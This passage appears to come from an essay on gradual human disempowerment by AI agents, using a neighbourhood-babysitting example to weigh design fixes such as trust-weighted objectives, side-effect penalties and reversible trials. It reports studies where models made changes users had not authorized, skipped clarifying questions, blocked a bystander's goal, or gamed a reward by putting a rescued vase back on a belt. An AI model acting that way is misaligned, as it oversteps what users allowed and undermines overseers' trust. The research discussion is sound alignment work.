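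If AI systems do most of the work, firms and governments depend less on people, even if none of those systems seeks power. Those that keep people involved may lose to competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to a permanent loss of human influence, and perhaps to human extinction.

Neighbours also do each other favours partly because they may need help themselves, which gives them more reason to be considerate. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems can supply more patience and affection than other people can. They add that faster cultural change could eliminate practices that took centuries to develop, before anyone understood what purpose they served.

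They expect people to find this hard to stop, because solving the problem in one place can move it to another. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays people who have lost their wages, those people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* compares this to a shell game, because each safeguard looks reasonable but relies on another institution under the same pressure.

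Later work suggests how people might lose the ability to resist. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026), institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck will keep reducing its role. People then get out of practice at making decisions, which makes further delegation look sensible, until they have formal authority but little real power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that deferring to an AI system is harmful only in some cases, such as when it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to judgments that are not really their own. If teams of people and AI systems with this problem outcompete people working alone, a growing share of important work could come to reflect values that people don't hold.

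*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts the most extreme conclusion, that well-aligned AI systems would disempower everyone. It argues that people would still own the capital, so they would receive the income and decide how to spend it. They would also tend to copy whoever was visibly flourishing, and a gradual problem would give them time to respond. The essay considers it far more likely that a few people would end up with most of the power, or that badly aligned AI systems would cause a catastrophe.

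These are good reasons to doubt that favours will vanish on the way to human extinction, but they give less reason to think the street will keep its favours. A household with enough money to buy childcare still can't buy a street where neighbours ask each other for help. Copying might even speed up the loss, because a street that has just switched to agents does better than neighbouring streets for seven periods. Streets that kept their favours would look better only later, when there might be none left.

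Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who interpret what is happening to them, organize against it and sometimes reverse it. Couchsurfing partly supports this, because two travellers started building a free alternative within days of the company's new fee. But the fee was sudden and easy to notice, whereas a slow decline in trust gives people no obvious moment to object. In Hyderabad, social ties were still sparser about two years after the lending stopped.

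Even if the neighbours noticed their mistake, they would find going back to favours discouraging. Once trust has run out, the first period of favours is worth only 7.5, compared with 9 for agents, and favours don't overtake agents until the eighth period. A short trial of favours would therefore look like a failure, and would mislead the neighbours just as the apparent success of a short trial of agents did. They would also have to start again together.

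## Ways to protect social practices in the objectives of AI systems

Favours between neighbours are hard to revive once trust is gone, so it makes sense to protect them in advance. Developers could change what AI agents optimize or limit what they may do, and communities could adopt the agents more carefully. Researchers have tested parts of these proposals, mostly in small simulated worlds, but none of the tests involved a practice like neighbours' favours.

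### Counting trust in the objective

The street's agents gave up favours because their objective left out trust. Even if developers add trust at its full value of 0.5 a unit in each period, the agents may still give up favours if they look only a limited number of periods ahead.

In the *n*th period after a permanent switch, the street is better off than it would have been with favours by 2.5 × 0.8ⁿ − 0.5. Adding this up over *N* periods gives a total gain of

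10 × (1 − 0.8ᴺ) − 0.5*N*

which is positive for every horizon up to 19 periods.

| Periods counted | Total gain from switching | Total gain if leftover trust also counts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.38 | −3.0 |
| 12 | 3.31 | −6.0 |
| 19 | 0.36 | −9.5 |
| 20 | −0.12 | −10.0 |

The last column adds the value of leftover trust, which was missing from the accounting. After 19 periods, a street that kept its favours still has 5 units of trust, while a street that switched has almost none. Each leftover unit will be worth another 2 in later periods. Once the objective includes this value, switching loses 0.5 for every period it lasts. An agent that decides about one favour at a time needs less foresight, because a favour makes up for its initial disadvantage of 2 within eight periods.

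Somebody still has to choose the weight on trust. The break-even weight is 0.4 a period, but nobody can measure trust precisely enough to tell 0.3 from 0.5. A developer would be choosing for millions of streets it knows nothing about. If users on a street of ten households choose their own weights, each agent will count only its own user's tenth of the trust, so a user would have to value trust more than eight times as highly before her agent arranged a favour.

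The objective of an AI system could also include its effects on people other than its user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a small grid to help one user while a bystander pursued its own goals. The study measured how much the bystander's actions affected what happened three steps later. In 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and how it was trained, the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random. In one layout, the assistant stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach.

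Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to value the user's and the bystander's influence equally. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant trained only for the user had reduced the bystander's influence. The new objective raised the bystander's influence in 52 per cent of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user did worse. The researchers add that equal weighting was only one option, and that there is no correct weighting to compare it with.

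An agent that counts trust also needs data about it, and collecting the data may damage that trust. If a neighbour's help raises a score, the parent can no longer tell whether she is helping out of kindness. If scoring cut the trust that each favour builds by more than a fifth, a favour would create less than 2 in value, and the agents would be right to book sitters. Agents might also raise the score pointlessly, for instance by prompting people to borrow ladders they don't need. An occasional anonymous survey of the whole street would be safer than scoring each household, though the agents would learn about a decline in trust much later.

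### Minimum levels and excluded dealings

Developers could instead set a minimum level of trust. If agents had to keep the street's trust at 3 units on average, they would arrange favours in three periods out of five and book sitters in the other two. The full value would average 9.3, compared with 9 if they always booked sitters and 9.5 if they always arranged favours. The agents would do no more than the minimum, because the rest of their objective still rewards booking. We would expect this from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, because a minimum only limits how far trust can fall.

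Keeping some dealings out of bargaining altogether avoids the need to measure trust, which setting a minimum level of trust would still require. For example, developers might let agents negotiate with trucking companies but forbid them to put a price on help between neighbours. Such a rule needs careful boundaries. If it covers only payments between neighbours, a parent's agent can still book a professional sitter, and the exchange of favours still disappears. Extending the rule to all childcare would mean that parents who have nobody to ask for help could not use their agents to hire a sitter.

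*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single score is a reasonable guide in narrow settings where people already accept trade-offs between the things they value, such as quality and cost when buying groceries, or time and comfort when planning a trip. By this standard, agents could bargain over a truck's detour but should be wary of bargaining over how much inconvenience a neighbour will tolerate. People will disagree about particular cases, since some would happily name a price for an evening's babysitting and others would be insulted by the question.

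The order in which an agent applies its limit and its objective also matters. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) puts the limit first, so that a system pursues its own objective only through actions acceptable to the people affected. It contrasts this with an earlier method that puts the assigned task first and reduces side effects only within a fixed allowance for doing the task less well. On the street, where a favour costs 2 more than a booking, agents with an allowance of 1 would never arrange a favour, however much trust was at stake.

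Limits also work only if agents keep to them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 ordinary office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of runs, the model made a change the user had not authorized. One such mistake was to comment on a linked internal ticket when asked to reply to a customer's email. Rates ranged from 5.5 per cent for the best model to 25.9 per cent for the worst, and newer models may do better. But these tasks had exact boundaries, such as which message the model could answer. A rule against pricing kindness would be much harder to state, and a breach would be harder to notice.

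### Penalties for side effects

All these methods require developers to know in advance that trust needs protecting. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which is meant to protect things that nobody thought to list. The method penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase.

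The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be how well the agent could do at goal *i* from then on if it took action *a* in situation *s*, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

adjusted reward(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

*R* is the reward for the agent's task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The scale is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), so the penalty does not depend on the units of the auxiliary goals.

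Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. In one, the shortest route to the target pushed a crate into a corner where it got stuck. An ordinary agent took that route, but an agent with the penalty took a longer one to avoid this, although nobody had told it that crates mattered. The auxiliary goals were chosen at random, and as few as five were enough for the penalty to work.

The penalty depends on a baseline, the state of the world with which designers compare an action's results. An obvious choice is the world as it was at the start. But an agent with this baseline may resist changes it didn't cause, and in one grid it blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone. Another choice is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. In a grid where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, an agent with this baseline collected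 the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without it. Turner and colleagues preferred to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removed the incentive to put the vase back. To catch delayed effects, the agent also has to predict what would follow.

Even this baseline can go wrong in the street example. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to find a neighbour who would take the child in an emergency, and that success at it equals the street's stock of trust. The table gives the first-period penalties before scaling.

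| State used for comparison | Trust in that state | Penalty for booking a sitter | Penalty for arranging a favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The street at the start | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent does nothing, and nobody minds the child | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent does nothing, and the parent asks the neighbour herself | 5 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent assumes that childcare wouldn't happen without its help, booking a sitter incurs no penalty, because trust would have faded anyway. Arranging a favour does incur one, because the formula counts increases as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues count both so that an agent gains nothing by avoiding being switched off. The penalty protects favours only if the agent predicts that the parent would otherwise have asked her neighbour. Even then, λ would have to exceed 10 to outweigh the 2 that a booking saves. After a few years with an agent, the parent might no longer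 ask anybody, and the penalty would then not protect favours even if the agent predicted her behaviour correctly.

Designers also have to choose whose options to protect. Yang and colleagues point out that attainable utility preservation measures the agent's own ability to pursue its auxiliary goals. An agent with a list of fifty paid sitters could deal with an emergency whether or not the neighbours trusted one another. *Q* would therefore have to measure what the residents could do for themselves.

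*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) concludes that the baseline, the measure of change and the strength of an impact penalty are all difficult to choose in practice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that this kind of penalty scales to more complex environments than the original grids.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid world based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashed a vat to save a drowning child. With a penalty based on random goals, the agent spared almost every vat. But it also spared vats on its route that had a person inside, rescuing the person in only 0.3 per cent of cases. Adding a reward for improving the other party's situation raised the rescue rate to 99.8 per cent. A penalty on change protects whatever already exists, including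 situations that people would be glad to escape, such as some neighbourly obligations.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language models. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several smaller models and adjusts λ automatically after each good or bad outcome. In a text adventure game, this cut ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent with no loss of reward. The adjustment needs quick feedback about what went wrong, which a slow decline in trust doesn't provide.

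### Norms and reasons

A record of choices shows what people picked but not why. If a parent accepts a sitter twenty times, her AI agent may infer that she prefers sitters, when she was actually embarrassed to ask her neighbour again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. In their account, a good assistant admits that it is uncertain about its user's values and leaves hard choices to the user. It also puts those values ahead of the user's immediate requests and respects other people's interests.

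They think developers partly do this already. When companies train chatbots on people's ratings, the raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it. A street could add a standard that an agent should mention a neighbour who might like to help before it books anyone. Neighbours would then keep doing each other favours if parents took up the suggestion, and nobody would have to assign a numerical value to trust.

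*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from AI systems to the companies, markets and governments around them. A company can reduce its users' wish for meaningful connection to "daily active users", which the market then reduces to quarterly revenue, so an agent that understood its user perfectly might still serve a distorted goal. The paper also warns that agents that ignore norms risk "fraying the matrix of informal understandings" on which social order depends.

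One proposed remedy is to give AI systems thick models of value, which record how values and norms fit together and what justifies them. For a parent who asks her neighbour to babysit, the model might record that she does so because she wants her child to know the people on the street. An AI agent could then work out that booking a sitter is fine when the neighbour is away, but that a cheaper sitter is no reason to stop asking the neighbour. A plain written instruction such as "be a good neighbour" gives less guidance, because it might mean asking for help more often or bothering people less.

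Interviews are one way to collect such values. Edelman and colleagues describe a method, developed by Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model asks people what they would pay attention to in deciding a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Someone who starts with a slogan may end up saying that the girl should be able to consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge which values it would be wiser to follow in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value was not chosen. This is encouraging evidence for the procedure, though agreeing on what advice a chatbot should give is easier than agreeing on who should look after whose child.

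Reasoning about norms could also help with the problem that each household gains by leaving the favours to others. Edelman and colleagues note that many people ask what would happen if everybody did what they are about to do. An agent that asked this on the street of ten households would see that they all lose if they all book sitters, so it would arrange the favour. This works only if nearly all the agents reason this way. If *k* households keep up favours, each gives up 2 and gains 0.25*k* in trust, so at least nine of the ten must take part for them to be better off than if everybody had switched to sitters. A company could attract customers by selling an agent that doesn't reason this way.

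Some evidence suggests that AI systems can learn unwritten norms. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew three principles from 3,456 interactions between people: predictable outcomes, shared values, and awareness of who has the advantage. A language model using these principles scored nearly four times as much with human partners as a baseline strategy did, and 43 per cent more than people scored with each other. This result shows coordination in an experimental task, which is a much narrower achievement than keeping up a social practice over years.

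Another weakness of learning norms from behaviour is that an agent copies whatever people currently do. If neighbours have stopped asking one another for help, it will learn that people here hire sitters. It may also learn to pass over the family that nobody invites. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many norms are oppressive, which is why they want people to agree on standards instead of having machines copy existing customs. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical."

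### Leaving room for goodwill

How people use agents may matter as much as what the agents optimize. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes from existing research that AI does not consistently erode or strengthen cooperation, and that its effects depend partly on the organizations and institutions in which people use it.

On the street, an agent could make favours easier instead of replacing them, for example by finding out which neighbours are free on Thursday and leaving the parent to ask one herself. This might halve the effort of arranging a favour, from 3 to 1.5. If the favour still built a full unit of trust, its total value would be 11 (8.5 for the task plus 2.5 for the trust), better than either the old favours or the sitters. It might build less trust because the parent had gone to less trouble, but it would still beat the old favours if it built more than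 0.4 of a unit. However, an agent that counted only the task would still book a sitter, which scores 9 against the assisted favour's 8.5, so developers would have to make the assisted favour a default or a rule.

In the Healdsburg introductions, people similarly did the talking once their agents had found a match. An agent that withdraws at that point lets two people learn about each other directly. Ideally it would also delete its record of who had helped whom, so that nobody could use it to keep a tally of favours. Companies that earn a fee for each booking have little reason to build such an agent, because they lose two customers whenever a pair of neighbours exchange phone numbers. A flat subscription would weaken the incentive to keep neighbours booking through the agent.

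When neighbours make an agreement, their agents could write it down without attaching a penalty. In Kessler and Leider's games, an unenforced handshake raised cooperation more than a weak enforced minimum did. But a broken promise can leave a child waiting, so neighbours might keep formal checks for safety and rely on goodwill for lateness. That fits Kuwabara's idea that trust grows through moderate risks. The neighbours should make the promise themselves, because a promise between their agents doesn't commit anyone's goodwill.

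For the same reason, people need to confirm any favours their agents arrange, but they can't always rely on current agents to ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested models that had been instructed to ask a question whenever a request was ambiguous. On tasks where the request could refer to more than one thing, the models went ahead without asking 38.8 per cent of the time. Even the best model did so in a fifth of these tasks.

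Asking people to approve everything would not work. A parent who gets thirty requests a day will start approving them without reading them, and her approval will mean no more than a default setting. Agents could handle routine messages alone and ask only when one person is giving something up for another. They should also make it easy to say no in private, or a neighbour's consent will mean little.

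### Trials that a street can reverse

Under any of these designs, it is still necessary to find out how agents affect a particular street. The street in the example does better for the first seven periods after the switch, so a trial should run well past that point, or measure trust directly and compare it with trust on similar streets without agents. Choosing the trial streets at random would make the comparison more reliable.

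The street also has to be able to return to favours. Suppose it tries agents for six periods and then switches back. It gains 4.4 during the trial but loses 7.4 while trust recovers, a net loss of 3. Each extra period adds 0.5 to that loss. The trial may provide information worth the loss, but the risk is a reason to begin with a few streets instead of a whole city, and to stop the trial early if trust falls to a set level.

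Software is much easier to reverse than its effects on people. *Learning to Undo* (2025) gave a learning system an estimate of which actions it could reverse and a way to return to an earlier state. In two simulated environments, this cut catastrophic failures and illegal actions by more than 99 per cent, and most of the benefit came from the ability to go back. Neighbours who delete their agents get their old procedures back but must rebuild trust through repeated favours. In Haifa, parents were still coming late four weeks after the fine had ended, so real recovery may be slower than the example assumes. Keeping some favours going during the trial might help people remember how to ask for them.

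One household can't keep a practice going by itself, so the people affected should decide together whether a trial begins and whether it continues. They include those who do most of the favours and those whom nobody asks, as well as the people who want an agent. A trial could end automatically unless residents vote to renew it, since it may otherwise continue only because nobody has organized a meeting. Residents should see how the trial has affected trust before they vote, because they will have noticed the time they saved but perhaps not any loss of trust.

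A simple majority may treat some people unfairly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that those most exposed to a harm should sometimes have more say, partly because they know more about it. They also discuss giving a veto to people with an especially strong claim. On the street, a neighbour might have a veto over becoming the default sitter but not over other people's use of agents. Another difficulty, raised by Edelman and colleagues, is that democratic decisions can take years while technology changes quickly. By the time a street had finished a careful trial, its residents might be using a different kind of agent.

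### The case against protection

Protecting a social practice also preserves the burdens it places on people. Suppose that one neighbour minds the child every Thursday, and that her evening accounts for 2 of the 3 units of burden in each favour. She gets a tenth of the resulting trust, worth 0.25, so each favour leaves her 1.75 worse off than a booked sitter would. The other nine households gain 2.25 between them. The street as a whole gains 0.5, but only because she bears that loss. A rule that kept AI agents out of childcare would make it harder for her to stop.

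Such a rule could also entrench exclusion. A family that has just moved in, or that the neighbours dislike, gets no favours and may depend on the formal service that the rule restricts. People who defend a practice often benefit from it, and those it disadvantages may have learned not to complain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly note that preferences in general can adapt to oppressive surroundings.

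One reply is that protection can limit what software does without requiring anything of people. The neighbour is still free to refuse, and her agent could refuse for her without giving a reason or quoting a price. This helps, but if enough people refuse, the practice ends, and her neighbours would have to accept that it had depended on someone who wanted to stop.

If people object to the burden, sharing the work is a better response. If the ten households took turns, then over ten periods each would give up one evening worth 2 and receive 2.5 in trust, so all would gain. Agents could help by noticing when the same person always says yes and suggesting somebody else. A strict rota would feel less like favours, though, so the agents might do better to step in only when the imbalance became large.

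When a practice excludes people, adding to it is a better response than abolishing it. Introductions can bring in newcomers, and an agent can ask for favours on behalf of someone who speaks little of the language. A paid service can remain available for people who have nobody to ask. In Kranton's model, however, each household that turns to the market makes it harder for the others to keep exchanging favours. Neighbours could reduce this risk by subsidizing the service for families who have no other help, instead of making it the default for everyone.

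Leaving agents unrestricted also harms people who had no say in the decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that disagreement matters little when one person's AI system hardly affects anybody else, since everyone can use their own, but becomes more dangerous when the systems substantially harm others. When a household stops asking for help, neighbours who valued being asked lose something without being consulted. A decision about restricting agents should therefore count the harms on both sides. If the regular sitters would pay more to end the favours than everyone else would pay to keep them, and sharing the work wouldn't change that, the neighbours should let the agents take over.
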